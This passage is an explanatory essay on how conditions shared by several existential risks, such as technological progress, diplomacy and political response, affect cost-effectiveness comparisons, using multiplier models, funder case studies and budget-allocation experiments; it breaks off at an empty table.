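# Factors common to many existential risks and how they change cost-effectiveness comparisons

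## Comparing work on existential risks, and what a shared driver is

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The most discussed examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control. Existential risks are a subset of global catastrophic risks, which also include disasters that would do harm around the world without ending or permanently stunting humanity's future. Foundations and governments that want to reduce these risks have limited budgets, so they have to compare them and decide where additional money would help most.

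A foundation with ten million dollars to give might compare three projects. It could fund vaccines against unknown pathogens, whose value depends on how quickly money produces a working vaccine and whether health ministries will buy one before an outbreak. It could support arms-control talks, whose value depends on whether rival governments will sign anything and whether leaders pay attention to a danger that has not yet materialised. Or it could fund research and policy work on AI, whose value depends on how much progress an extra researcher brings, whether legislators act on early warnings, and whether rival states would accept common rules. The staff must guess at all of these, and their estimates for the three projects rely on the same few guesses about technology and politics. If they are too hopeful about legislators in one estimate, they are probably too hopeful in the others. Studying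 any single project more closely will not show them whether this shared error distorts the comparison or cancels out.

Real funders have met the same difficulty as this hypothetical foundation. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, once surveyed work that applies to several catastrophic risks, such as stockpiling food and regulating new technology, and said it did not understand well how more money for that work would lower the risk.

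### Good done per extra dollar

The foundation wants to know marginal cost-effectiveness, which is the good done by the next unit of money or work, given what others already spend. A new donor may do more good by funding work on a smaller problem that nearly everybody ignores than on a huge one on which governments spend billions.

Nobody can observe this quantity for an event that has never happened, so people break it into parts. The usual parts are importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written by an organisation that gives career advice, has the names scale, solvability and neglectedness, and adds personal fit for readers who are choosing a job. Used loosely, these are headings for a discussion. Defined as ratios, they multiply into exactly what the foundation is after:

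- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

The percentage of the problem solved is the denominator of the first ratio and the numerator of the second, so it cancels. The percentage increase in resources cancels in the same way between the second and third ratios, which leaves good done per extra dollar.

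We can calculate the product with made-up numbers. Suppose solving each per cent of a problem does 10,000 units of good, and each one per cent rise in resources solves 0.1 per cent of the problem. If the world spends $50 million a year on the problem, a grant of $100,000 raises spending by 0.2 per cent, solves 0.02 per cent of the problem and does 200 units of good. If the world spends $5 billion a year, the same grant does 2 units.

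In February 2017, 80,000 Hours stopped scoring solvability qualitatively and defined it as the share of a problem that doubling resources would solve. A doubling might remove between 10 and 100 per cent of the damage where progress is easy, and perhaps 1 per cent where it is slow.

Because of this cancelling, a funder can raise a problem's tractability score by defining the problem more narrowly, without changing anything real. If "pandemics" becomes "engineered pandemics", a dollar solves a larger share of the problem, but each per cent solved is worth correspondingly less. A tractability score therefore means little until it is multiplied by the other two factors. Even the product is a rough guide. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, an essay on how the effective altruism movement chooses its causes, quotes a warning that outstanding opportunities may lie in causes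 that the three-factor split ranks low.

### Four conditions that several risks have in common

A shared driver is a condition of the world that affects the cost-effectiveness of work on several existential risks at once. Four of them matter most here.

The response rate of technology is how much technical progress additional money or skilled people produce. Vaccine research, asteroid deflection and technical work on AI safety all become more cost-effective if laboratories can easily turn funding into results, and less cost-effective if progress is limited by something money cannot change.

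Governments can use a draft treaty, a shared monitoring network or a hotline only if relations between them are good enough. A donor can fund excellent preparatory work on verification that achieves nothing because two governments have stopped talking.

Another driver is how politicians respond to new threats. They may act on a warning, wait for the first disaster, or let the matter drop. Their response affects neglectedness as well as tractability. If governments reliably spend heavily after a scare, a dollar given today is a smaller share of what the world will eventually spend.

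The last is the quality of information about risks, meaning how well people know the size of each danger and what would reduce it. This varies greatly between risks. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, could draw on a geologic record for asteroid impacts but found little evidence of any kind for AI. For nuclear war, the estimates it reports for this century range from negligible to above 80 per cent.

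A driver need not affect every risk equally. A risk's sensitivity to a driver is how strongly the cost-effectiveness of work on that risk changes when the driver changes. Willis and colleagues list what could reduce the risk from each of six hazards over the next decade, which gives a rough picture of sensitivity. Better technical capability is listed for every hazard except nuclear war, and agreement or coordination between countries is listed for every hazard except supervolcanoes. A funder who became more optimistic about diplomacy would therefore have good reason to reconsider work on arms control, but little reason to reconsider work on supervolcanoes.

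### Three things that are easy to confuse with a shared driver

A risk factor is a condition that raises total existential risk without itself being an existential catastrophe, and a security factor is one that lowers that risk. The standard example of a risk factor is tension between great powers. Some conditions are both risk factors and shared drivers, but a shared driver may change only how much money achieves, without changing the probability of catastrophe. For example, if a new laboratory method doubles the vaccine research that a dollar buys, the world is no safer until someone funds that research.

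The RAND study by Willis and colleagues names four common factors behind all six of its hazards: technological change, the maturity of global governance, failures of human development, and interactions among the hazards. Two of these are easy to confuse with the drivers above, but they concern the level of risk. "The rate of technological change" is how fast new technology arrives, whereas the response rate is how much faster it would arrive with more funding. A field can be advancing quickly even if one more grant would not speed it up.

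*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI, first under business as usual and then assuming that organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to deal with them. Expected severity was lower for all 24 risks under the second assumption, but by unequal amounts. These amounts can't be read directly as sensitivities, because the study gives three possible reasons for the larger drops: the experts may think mitigation is more tractable for those risks, mitigation may already be under way, or the risks may have started higher and so had more room to fall. Only the first reason is close to what a funder wants to know, and the survey cannot separate it from the others.

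Correlation between risks concerns whether the catastrophes happen in the same possible futures, whereas a shared driver concerns whether efforts to prevent them succeed in the same futures. Suppose there are two extinction risks of 10 per cent each. If they are independent, humanity survives both with a probability of 81 per cent, and removing one raises that to 90, a gain of nine points. If they always strike together, the chance of survival is already 90 per cent, and removing one gains nothing because the other would still cause extinction. If they never strike together, the gain is ten points. Risks can share a driver without being correlated. As far as anyone knows, an asteroid strike and an engineered pandemic are unrelated, yet the value of work on both depends on how much progress extra funding produces in engineering and biology. Linked risks can also respond differently to funding.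 Willis and colleagues note that a very large asteroid impact could help to trigger a supervolcano. Deflecting the asteroid is at least an experimental option, but they know of no credible way to prevent an eruption, so more productive research funding might greatly help work on asteroids and do almost nothing for work on eruptions.

Finally, a single project may help with two risks. Willis and colleagues point out that evacuation and civil defence prepared for a small asteroid would also help after a limited nuclear attack or near an erupting supervolcano. The ability to deflect an asteroid, by contrast, has little other use. That is a reason to count all the benefits of civil defence when valuing it, which the funder can do in that project's own estimate. A driver differs because it alters the value of many projects, including ones with no benefits in common, whether or not anybody is trying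 to change the driver.

### Where the question already comes up

Hardly anyone has written about shared drivers under that name. A shortage of researchers may be part of the reason. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* reports that very few organisations do dedicated research on such big-picture questions, and that their teams are very small. Still, existing research agendas already contain the component ideas.

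Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists*, from July 2020, is a long, nested list of questions for people who prioritize improving the long-term future. All four drivers appear in it. The questions of how "hard" technical developments are and how much "effort" will go into them appear three times, under AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology. The broadest version, how hard solvable technical problems are in general, appears once, as a sub-question about AI safety, though the answer would matter just as much for pathogens. The competence of elites and of society at large comes under the comparative advantage of longtermists. Forecasting has its own heading, and great-power war falls under risk factors. The arrangement is reasonable for such a broad list, but a reader who works through the biotechnology questions and then the AI questions may answer the same question twice without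 noticing if the answers conflict. Convergence Analysis saw this gap and listed as future work the question of how beliefs about the various items should affect one another.

A second collection, Effective Thesis' *Prioritising existential and catastrophic risk reduction*, comes closer. This page for students looking for a research topic includes the question of how to divide funds among prevention, mitigation and other social investments when several catastrophic risks are present at once. It also includes a question from the Forethought Foundation about how to spend on a portfolio of correlated extinction risks. Finally, it repeats the philosopher Toby Ord's request for researchers to identify the major risk and security factors and work out how cost-effective it is to change them at the margin. Ord's request covers the value of working on a factor itself, but not how that factor changes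 the value of everything else a funder might support.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), by a group at National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan, reviews two decades of benefit-cost analysis and finds that most economic models still treat hazards independently. Most studies also cover only one risk, such as AI, a pandemic or climate change. The article instead pools all non-natural risks and estimates the benefit of halving the total over a century. This estimate is useful for arguing that the world spends too little on these risks as a whole, but it doesn't help someone choose which of them to work on, because pooling removes the differences on which that choice depends.

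### How a scoring exercise can hide a driver

A recent attempt to rank projects by cost-effectiveness shows how this happens in practice. It concerns the security of AI systems, for instance against theft and sabotage, rather than existential risk as a whole, but its method is explicit enough to take apart. For Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, a workshop of 14 experts rated candidate projects for importance, and seven other experts rated the effort each would take. The researchers then searched for existing efforts on each project and scored all 68 candidates with one formula:

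Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

This formula resembles the three-factor split. Effort stands in inversely for tractability, and the number of existing efforts stands in for neglectedness. The "+1" counts the new project. Gekker and colleagues lacked information about how much each participant contributes, so they divide the value equally among everyone in the field, including the newcomer. They also converted importance ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. An online hub of security resources had the highest overall score, 2.29, despite a modest importance of 8.75. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems had the highest importance, 46.89, but an overall score of 0.18.

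Much of that gap comes from effort and crowding. Effort here includes organisational complexity, coordination and the difficulty of carrying the project out, as well as money. To rate the deterrence strategy, an expert therefore had to judge how readily the US government takes up a new kind of threat. Rating intelligence sharing with AI companies, public-private partnerships and government background checks for sensitive staff required the same judgement. Each expert's guess went into all four scores, and the averages then blended it with everything else that makes a project hard. The formula has no term for this guess, so readers cannot remove it, question it or try another value. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses, including small panels, a scale that may magnify extreme ratings, and confidential projects that they could not count. A larger panel would make the averages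 more stable, but it would not address a guess that all the experts share.

Suppose, for illustration, that officials are twice as easy to work with as the experts assumed, so that those four projects take half the effort and nothing else changes. Their scores double, which takes background checks from 0.48 to 0.96 and from eleventh place to fifth, past a risk-management framework for AI agents and a set of technical security standards, although nobody has learned anything new about background checks. The deterrence strategy rises to 0.36, still well short of the top ten. The order of the four projects among themselves doesn't change, because all four scores doubled.

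## When a common factor cancels out and when it changes the ranking

In the AI security example, more helpful officials left four projects in the same order relative to each other but moved one of them past several projects outside that group. A short formula explains both results and also covers a case the example left out, in which a driver helps every project, but some more than others.

### The multiplier model

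Let F stand for the state of a shared driver, with F = 1 as the funder's current best guess. If the driver is the response rate of technology, F = 2 means that a research dollar produces twice as much progress as the funder supposed. For work on any risk i:

Cost-effectivenessᵢ = Aᵢ × F^bᵢ

A is the cost-effectiveness at the best guess, where F is 1, because 1 raised to any power is 1. The exponent b is the sensitivity of work on that risk to the driver. When F doubles, work with a sensitivity of 1 becomes twice as cost-effective, work with a sensitivity of 0.2 gains about 15 per cent, and work with a sensitivity of 0 gains nothing. If b is negative, the work becomes less cost-effective as F rises.

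To compare two risks, divide one by the other:

Ratio = (A₁ ÷ A₂) × F^(b₁ − b₂)

If the two sensitivities are equal, the exponent is zero and F cancels out. A funder can then be badly wrong about the driver and still rank the two risks correctly. The best split of a fixed budget between them also stays the same. But F still affects how much good a wrong choice loses. If one project does 6 units of good per dollar and another does 4, choosing the second loses 2 units per dollar. If F doubles both, the same mistake loses 4.

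If the sensitivities differ, the ranking can reverse. Setting the ratio equal to 1 gives the value of F at which the two risks tie:

Crossover F = (A₁ ÷ A₂)^(1 ÷ (b₂ − b₁))

Suppose the first risk has A = 6 and b = 0.2, and the second has A = 4 and b = 1. At the best guess (F = 1), the first leads by 6 to 4. They tie at F ≈ 1.66, and at F = 2 the second leads by 8 to about 6.9. A funder who thinks the driver might be twice as favourable as the best guess therefore can't be sure which risk to work on, even if they know both values of A exactly.

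A shared driver is unlikely to change the ranking of two risks that are almost equally sensitive to it. If the first risk had a sensitivity of 0.9 instead of 0.2, the driver would have to be about 58 times as favourable as the best guess before work on the second risk became as cost-effective as work on the first. So the funder should look for projects that respond very differently to the same driver, and can usually ignore small differences in sensitivity.

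When the two projects' sensitivities have opposite signs, a smaller change in F is enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose the driver is politicians' readiness to act on new threats. The first project is a private food stockpile, which is worth less if governments are willing to build their own, so its sensitivity is, say, −0.5. The second lobbies for rules on dangerous biology and again has a sensitivity of 1. The two now tie at F ≈ 1.31, and at F = 2 the lobbying leads by 8 to 4.2.

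### Causes that the driver does not touch

Many funders also choose between reducing existential risk and other work, such as malaria prevention. We can add to the example an outside cause that does 5 units of good per dollar whatever the state of the driver. This figure is invented, like the others in the example, which stay the same.

| F | First risk (A = 6, b = 0.2) | Second risk (A = 4, b = 1) | Outside cause |
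|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.66 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 8 | 5 |

The outside cause is best when F is below about 0.40, the first risk when F is between about 0.40 and 1.66, and the second risk when F is above 1.66.

If both risks instead have a sensitivity of 1, the driver cancels between them, and the first leads the second by three to two at every value of F. But at F = 0.8 the two risks score 4.8 and 3.2, while the option outside existential risk scores 5, so the money would do the most good there. A foundation whose charter limits it to existential risk could ignore this driver, but one that also funds malaria nets would have to account for it, and might find that the driver matters more than anything it could learn about either risk.

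### Which inputs moved Rethink Priorities' estimates

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has made the most sustained attempt to compare existential risk, global health and animal welfare on one scale. In 2023 it began a series of reports, starting with *Causes and uncertainty*, that tested the common view among effective altruists that anyone who wants to maximise expected value should put existential risk first. (Expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.) It found that this view depends on assumptions nobody can check.

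In her report for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. She simulated twelve hypothetical projects that each spend $100 million on reducing existential risk. The projects differed in how likely they were to have any effect, how likely that effect was to be good, how much harm they did if they backfired, and how much they lowered the risk if they worked. She measured risk reductions in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

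Duffy estimated that buying malaria nets saved about 19 years of healthy life per $1,000. Her most cautious existential risk scenario came to 13, two middling ones to 188 and 200, and the best one she considered possible to 844. Only scenarios she called implausible reached the thousands. Campaigns to free hens from cages came to 1,132 using Rethink Priorities' own estimates of how much hens can suffer, and 73 using much lower estimates. Duffy treated any gap of less than a factor of ten as too small to trust. By that standard, existential risk work clearly beats malaria nets once it removes more than about 1.5 basis points of risk per billion dollars.

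A rough calculation comes close to her figures and keeps the common inputs separate from the others. Lowering the risk by one basis point for 8 billion people over 150 years saves, on average, 0.0001 × 8 billion × 150 = 120 million years of life. If that costs $1 billion, each $1,000 saves 120 years. In one of her middling scenarios, $1 billion lowers the risk by 1.6 basis points, which gives 192 years per $1,000 by this calculation and 188 in her simulation.

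The estimates for all existential risk projects use the same 8 billion people and 150 years, but each project has its own basis points. If a funder counts 75 years instead of 150, each of these projects loses about half its value and their order stays the same, while malaria nets stay at 19. The number of years counted is a choice about values rather than a condition of the world, so it isn't a shared driver, but it affects the estimates in the same way as a shared driver with a sensitivity of 1.

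Counting the distant future again makes the common factor far larger. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about the series, Clatterbuck (2024) reported her colleague Arvo Muñoz Morán's estimates of how much value lies ahead if humanity avoids extinction. His baseline assumes constant risk and the same amount of value in each period. If risk is high now but falls later, and value grows with the cube of time, the future is worth 110 million times as much as in the baseline. By contrast, researchers surveyed typically estimate that an effective project reduces risk by between 0.1 and 10 basis points per billion dollars, a hundredfold range.

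The simulation software that Rethink Priorities released with the series gave a similar result. Its estimates depended most on how long humanity's successors last and how fast they spread through space. Longer survival and faster spread both raise the value of any project that works by preventing extinction, whether from a pandemic or from AI. So these two inputs have the most influence on whether work on existential risk beats malaria nets, but little influence on which existential risk to work on.

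Some factors do not cancel out. Clatterbuck argues that how humanity survives may matter more than whether it does, and the value of a project that improves the quality of the future does not scale with the future's length in the same way as the value of one that only prevents extinction. She also reports that a project's value depends strongly on its persistence, meaning how long it keeps the risk down. Persistence does not cancel because it varies from project to project. Congress might overturn a law after five years, whereas another measure might last a century. The chance of backfiring does not cancel either, and it matters most for projects that remove only a few basis points of risk.

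A slight extra dislike of wasting money or doing harm reverses the ranking of Duffy's two middling scenarios. The first is worth 200 years per $1,000 and, if it has any effect, has a 45 per cent chance of raising the risk. The second is worth 188 years and has a 10 per cent chance. A funder who cares only about averages would be indifferent between them or slightly prefer the first. A funder with the extra dislike would rate the first as worse than doing nothing but still find the second worth funding. The same attitude applies to both projects, but it changes their order because it lowers the first one's value much more.

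### A shared setting that reverses the choice of cause

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that divides donations among eight other funds, using a model that scores them all on one scale. Three of the eight deal with global catastrophic risks: Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity, and two funds run by the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, one for nuclear weapons policy and one for AI. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first distribution was more than $700,000.

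Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* includes a worked example for a donor who cares only about humans and gives some weight to the far future. The example runs the calculation twice, changing only how the simulated results are weighted. In the first run, the donor is risk-neutral, so a fund's score is the plain average of its results. In the second, the donor distrusts the most optimistic simulations, so results in the top 2.5 per cent count for less the higher they are, and those in the top 0.1 per cent count for nothing.

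| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Score with optimistic results discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The three catastrophic-risk funds keep their order in both columns, with biosecurity first, nuclear second and AI last. But they go from vastly better than GiveWell to doing net harm. Nearly all of their average value came from a few simulations with enormous benefits, and without those the average is slightly negative. Spreading money across all three funds would not protect a donor against this change, because it affects all three at once.

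A donor may also be unsure which attitude to take, and the allocation then depends heavily on how they combine the two. Suppose the donor gives the sceptical view 80 per cent of the weight and the risk-neutral view 20 per cent. If each view controls its own share of $10 million, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. If the donor averages the scores instead, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still far larger than any figure in the tens of thousands. Uncertainty about a shared driver raises the same problem whenever one of its possible values makes existential risk work astronomically valuable, because that value largely determines the average, however unlikely it is.

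Attitudes to risk, the moral weight of animals, and the degree of doubt about whether far-future effects are good or bad are among the inputs that most affect how the fund splits its money. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* rates all three as at least as important as cost-effectiveness. The moral weight of animals changes the score of the outside cause but not the catastrophic-risk scores. The other two affect all the catastrophic-risk funds together. So does an assumption that Rethink Priorities staff described in reply to readers: the estimates for these funds largely assume that existential risk is unusually high now and will drop if humanity gets through the present period. They adopted it partly because it makes the calculation manageable and partly because many people in the field believe it.

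These common inputs help little in deciding how to divide money among biosecurity, nuclear and AI work, which depends on how the total risk of extinction is split among the three dangers. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, these shares are uncertain enough that small changes in them can move large parts of the allocation. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* therefore expresses less confidence in the split among those three funds than in the rest of its recommendations.

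### When one fund escapes the common factor

Progress in AI could overturn the work of charities in almost any field. It might make a vaccine programme obsolete, or change the politics that an arms-control campaign relies on. When the fund launched, Rethink Priorities allowed for this by cutting the estimated cost-effectiveness of every fund except the AI one by 40 per cent. A staff member chose that figure after informally asking several people, including some at AI companies.

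In the multiplier model, seven funds had a sensitivity of 1 to this factor and the AI fund had a sensitivity of 0. The cut therefore cancelled out in comparisons of biosecurity with nuclear work, and even with malaria nets. It could only change how the AI fund compared with the rest. In the risk-neutral example above, which leaves out the cut, Sentinel Bio scores about ten times as high as the AI fund. A 40 per cent cut would reduce that to about six times, and the cut would have to exceed 90 per cent before the AI fund came first. For the sceptical donor, no cut would be enough, because the AI fund's score is negative and GiveWell's stays positive however small it becomes.

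The full allocation, which combines many such views, gave a similar result. One reader doubted that ordinary animal welfare work should get 46 per cent of the money when AI might transform the world. Staff replied that a larger cut would not change that share much, and that raising the cut to 90 per cent gave AI work little more money. The increase reduced the total for catastrophic risks, probably because the cut also applied to biosecurity and nuclear work.

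Staff acknowledged that a uniform cut is hard to defend. Some AI disasters could involve engineered diseases, so protective equipment might keep or gain value as AI advances. Rethink Priorities has since given each fund its own multiplier for the effects of AI, which can be above or below 1. AI progress can now change how biosecurity and nuclear work rank against each other, which it couldn't under a uniform cut, but the modellers have to estimate eight numbers instead of one.

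### How much to pay for a basis point

Funders often want a simpler test, such as a maximum price for each basis point of risk removed. Nuño Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026) reviews ten ways of judging such interventions. He wrote it for the charity evaluator SoGive several years before posting it, so its funding and staffing figures are old.

Randomised trials of averted extinction are impossible because nobody can rerun the world. Scoring rubrics are feasible, but a project with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as good. Copying another funder's standard can go wrong if that funder is also copying someone else's. Sempere recommends without reservation both estimating intermediate outputs, such as good research papers or contact with policymakers, and setting thresholds that make at least the easy decisions obvious.

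He also points out that people who put a price on existential risk may be answering any of three questions: what the lives at stake are worth, how much risk reduction would match the best global health charities, or how cheaply a donor can buy risk reduction. He illustrates the first and last with headphones. He would pay $6,000 for a good pair if he had to, but he doesn't, because excellent ones cost less than $500.

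A funder choosing between causes faces the second question, and its answer depends on all the common inputs. Saving a life through global health costs about $5,000. One basis point of extinction risk among 8 billion people is 800,000 expected deaths, so if only people alive today count, existential risk work matches global health at about $4 billion per basis point. Counting later generations raises the break-even figure for every existential risk. Duffy's threshold of 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, or about $670 million per basis point, is lower mainly because she required existential risk work to be ten times as good as malaria nets.

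The third question is the one a funder faces when choosing among existential risks, and the value of the future doesn't affect the answer. Sempere estimated the price at which the existential risk community could eliminate all the risk by spending all its money. He assumed funds of $3 billion to $15 billion and a total risk of 7 to 30 per cent, which gave an average of $5.4 million per basis point. He would enthusiastically fund anything cheaper. He then imagined a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from 100 per cent to zero. This gave a median of about $3 billion per basis point, and he would reject anything more expensive.

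A project that costs $100 million per basis point is therefore excellent value compared with malaria nets, but nearly twenty times as expensive as Sempere's ambitious standard. The funder was right to move money from global health to existential risk, and should keep looking for better projects within existential risk.

Sempere also proposes a middle threshold, the cost of technical research on AI safety. His median estimate is about $27 million per basis point, but the range runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, and SoGive's editor suspected that several of the inputs were wrong. Shared factors affect this kind of benchmark differently from a fixed price. If research turns out to be half as productive as expected, a laboratory project on pandemics will cost twice as much per basis point and may exceed a fixed limit it used to meet. But if AI safety research is equally sensitive, its cost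 also doubles, and the comparison between the two stays the same. A fixed price is better for deciding whether to fund work on existential risk at all, while a benchmark from a similar field is better for choosing among projects within it.

### Where the multiplier model fails

The model has only one driver, F, but real risks depend on several. Multiplying in a second driver, G, with its own sensitivity c, gives A × F^b × G^c. This form assumes that doubling F has the same proportional effect whatever the value of G, which is often untrue. For example, better sensors for checking a disarmament treaty help a great deal if the governments concerned might sign one, but almost not at all if distrust would stop them anyway. In the extreme case, the weaker of the two drivers sets the limit, and improving the stronger one achieves nothing. A funder who estimated the sensitivity to technology in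 a period of good relations would then overestimate it by using the same figure in a period of bad relations.

Drivers can also be correlated. The 2023 software from Rethink Priorities drew each uncertain input independently, and its developers warned that this might matter a lot. If risk-reduction projects tended to backfire in the same futures in which humanity spreads fastest through space, their expected value could become hugely negative. Nobody has shown that such a link exists, but few people have looked for one. The current model also leaves out most effects that one grant has on another. Rethink Priorities singles out AI policy, where several groups try to influence the same governments and one group's blunder could damage the others' prospects.

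Sensitivities are also very hard to measure. Estimating one directly would require knowing the cost-effectiveness of the same work at two values of the driver, and for existential risk nobody has a reliable figure at even one. The 40 per cent cut for AI, which influenced a real fund's decisions, came from informal conversations and judgement. But a range is often enough for a funder. In the invented example, if the first risk's sensitivity could be anything from 0 to 0.6, the crossover lies between 1.5 and about 2.8. If the driver is very unlikely to be more than 1.5 times as favourable as the best guess, the first risk stays ahead, and better estimates of the driver or the sensitivities would not change the decision. If the driver might well be twice as favourable, research on them could be worth paying for.

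Finally, cost-effectiveness may not follow a power of F. This hardly matters for small changes, because any smooth, positive relationship looks like a power law over a short enough stretch, and b is then the percentage change in cost-effectiveness for each one per cent change in the driver. For large changes, the formula can fail. With a positive A, it can never produce a negative number, so it could not reproduce the negative estimates for the three catastrophic-risk funds when the donor began to distrust optimistic simulations. It also misses thresholds. For example, work on a treaty may achieve almost nothing until relations between two governments reach a certain point, and a great deal after that. If a funder expects a change that large, it's safer to estimate each project's value separately under good relations and under bad ones, without using the exponent.

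## How the total level of risk changes the value of reducing one risk

The multiplier model takes each project's effect as given and scales it according to outside conditions. But each existential risk also directly changes the value of reducing the others. A vaccine that stops an extinction-level pandemic does lasting good only if nothing else ends humanity soon afterwards. Background risk, the risk from all dangers other than the one a project addresses, therefore affects every estimate a funder makes. Philosophers who study extinction have argued that high background risk makes each project less valuable. Economists who study survivable disasters have argued the opposite, and both can be right.

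### Survival as a product

When risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

Chance of survival = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × …

Suppose a project raises the chance of surviving an engineered pandemic by one percentage point. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving everything else, the project raises its overall chance of survival by 0.8 points. If the chance of surviving everything else is 10 per cent, the increase is 0.1 points, because nine times out of ten something else would kill the people the project saved.

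Much of this cancels when a funder compares two existential risks. Cutting the first risk by one point adds s₂ × s₃ × …, and cutting the second by one point adds s₁ × s₃ × …, so the first cut is worth s₂ ÷ s₁ times as much as the second. A funder choosing between pandemics and nuclear war can ignore the risk from AI, because it reduces the value of both cuts by the same proportion. A one-point cut is worth more for whichever of the two risks humanity is less likely to survive.

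*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an extreme example. Suppose humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6 per cent. Raising the first chance from 4 to 9 per cent increases the overall chance to 3.6 per cent. Raising the second from 40 to 80 per cent increases it only to 3.2 per cent, although that improvement is eight times as large in percentage points.

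The same arithmetic applies to people choosing a career. *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* recommends the cause in which someone can most reduce total risk, which may not be the one where they can most reduce the individual risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone could remove either one point of AI risk or three points of pandemic risk, and pandemic risk is 10 per cent. If AI risk is 20 per cent, the AI work adds 0.9 points to overall survival and the pandemic work adds 2.4. If AI risk is 80 per cent, the AI work still adds 0.9 points but the pandemic work adds only 0.6. The two are equal when AI risk is 70 per cent. People who think AI will very probably cause extinction therefore have a reason to work on AI even if they would be much better at reducing another risk.

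### Dividing a budget, in theory and in experiments

To divide a whole budget, Elga and colleagues calculate one ratio for each risk:

Ratio = chance of surviving the risk ÷ addressability

A risk's addressability is the number of percentage points that spending the whole budget on it would add to the chance of surviving it. The chance of survival divided by addressability is called "complacency", because it is high when humanity will probably survive the risk anyway or can do little about it. The funder should start with the risk that has the lowest complacency. Spending on that risk raises the chance of surviving it, and so raises its complacency. Once its complacency equals the next lowest, the funder should divide further money equally between those two risks, then among three, and so on until the money runs out.

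Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend on two risks, and humanity has a 20 per cent chance of surviving one and a 40 per cent chance of surviving the other. Spending the whole budget on either risk would raise the chance of surviving it by 40 percentage points. Dividing each survival chance by those 40 points gives ratios of 0.5 and 1, so the first $50 million goes to the worse risk and raises its survival chance to 40 per cent. The funder then splits the other $50 million equally, which raises both chances to 50 per cent and overall survival to 25 per cent. Splitting the whole budget evenly would give an overall survival chance of 40% × 60% = 24%, and so would spending it all on the worse risk.

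Elga and colleagues recruited 2,072 people online in the United States to test whether people divide money this way. In the first experiment, 783 people each played the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. They divided a hypothetical $100 million among three disasters, knowing the probability of each and how much the full budget would reduce it. Each person did this six times, with problems from a set of 120.

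The participants spread the money too evenly. On a scale where an equal three-way split scores 1.10, their allocations averaged 1.03, while the best allocations averaged 0.83. The participants also gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. In a simple model fitted to their choices, they gave the chance of survival only about a quarter of the weight it needed. They were much better at noticing where money would go furthest, giving addressability about four-fifths of the weight it needed.

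In a second experiment, with 1,289 new participants, the researchers tried to correct this by describing the effects as increases in the chance of avoiding each disaster. For 492 of the participants, they also calculated the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance. Neither change helped, and 59 per cent of those who saw the factors failed an attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each with its effect on total risk, instead of a list of separate projects.

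Another experiment found a similar bias at lower levels of risk. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5, 5 or 10 per cent chance of losing all their earnings and their place in the game. They could pay a small fixed amount to halve the risk in a round, which reduced it by the most percentage points when it was highest. Participants spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones, and they went "extinct" more often than they would have with the best strategy.

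For real funders, the size of the first group's error depends on how high the risks are. Elga and colleagues drew survival chances at random from 1 to 99 per cent, so in many of their problems humanity was almost certain not to survive. When Elga described the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader pointed out that humanity's starting chance in one of the examples was below 0.1 per cent. The reader argued that if each risk is at most 10 per cent, adding up the reductions gives nearly the right answer. Elga agreed that the effect is then modest. If humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving one risk and a 99 per cent chance of surviving another, reducing the worse risk by one percentage point is worth 10 per cent more than reducing the other by the same amount. If the chance of surviving the worse risk is 80 per cent, it is worth about 24 per cent more. These differences are far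 smaller than the hundredfold range in researchers' estimates of how much risk a billion dollars can remove.

Spreading money evenly may also be more sensible in practice than it was in the experiments. The participants knew that every dollar spent on a given risk would reduce it by the same amount, which Elga and colleagues accept is unrealistic. If the first dollars spent on a risk usually reduce it the most, a funder has a good reason to spend some money on each risk.

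### When two catastrophes would strike together

The product rule holds only for independent risks. Whether or not risks are independent, removing one changes the outcome only in futures where that catastrophe alone would have struck. For two risks of 10 per cent each, the gain from removing one is therefore 10 percentage points minus the chance that both strike. The gains of 9, 10 and 0 points given earlier are special cases.

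| How the two risks are related | Chance of surviving both | Gain from removing one | Further gain from removing the other |
|---|---|---|---|
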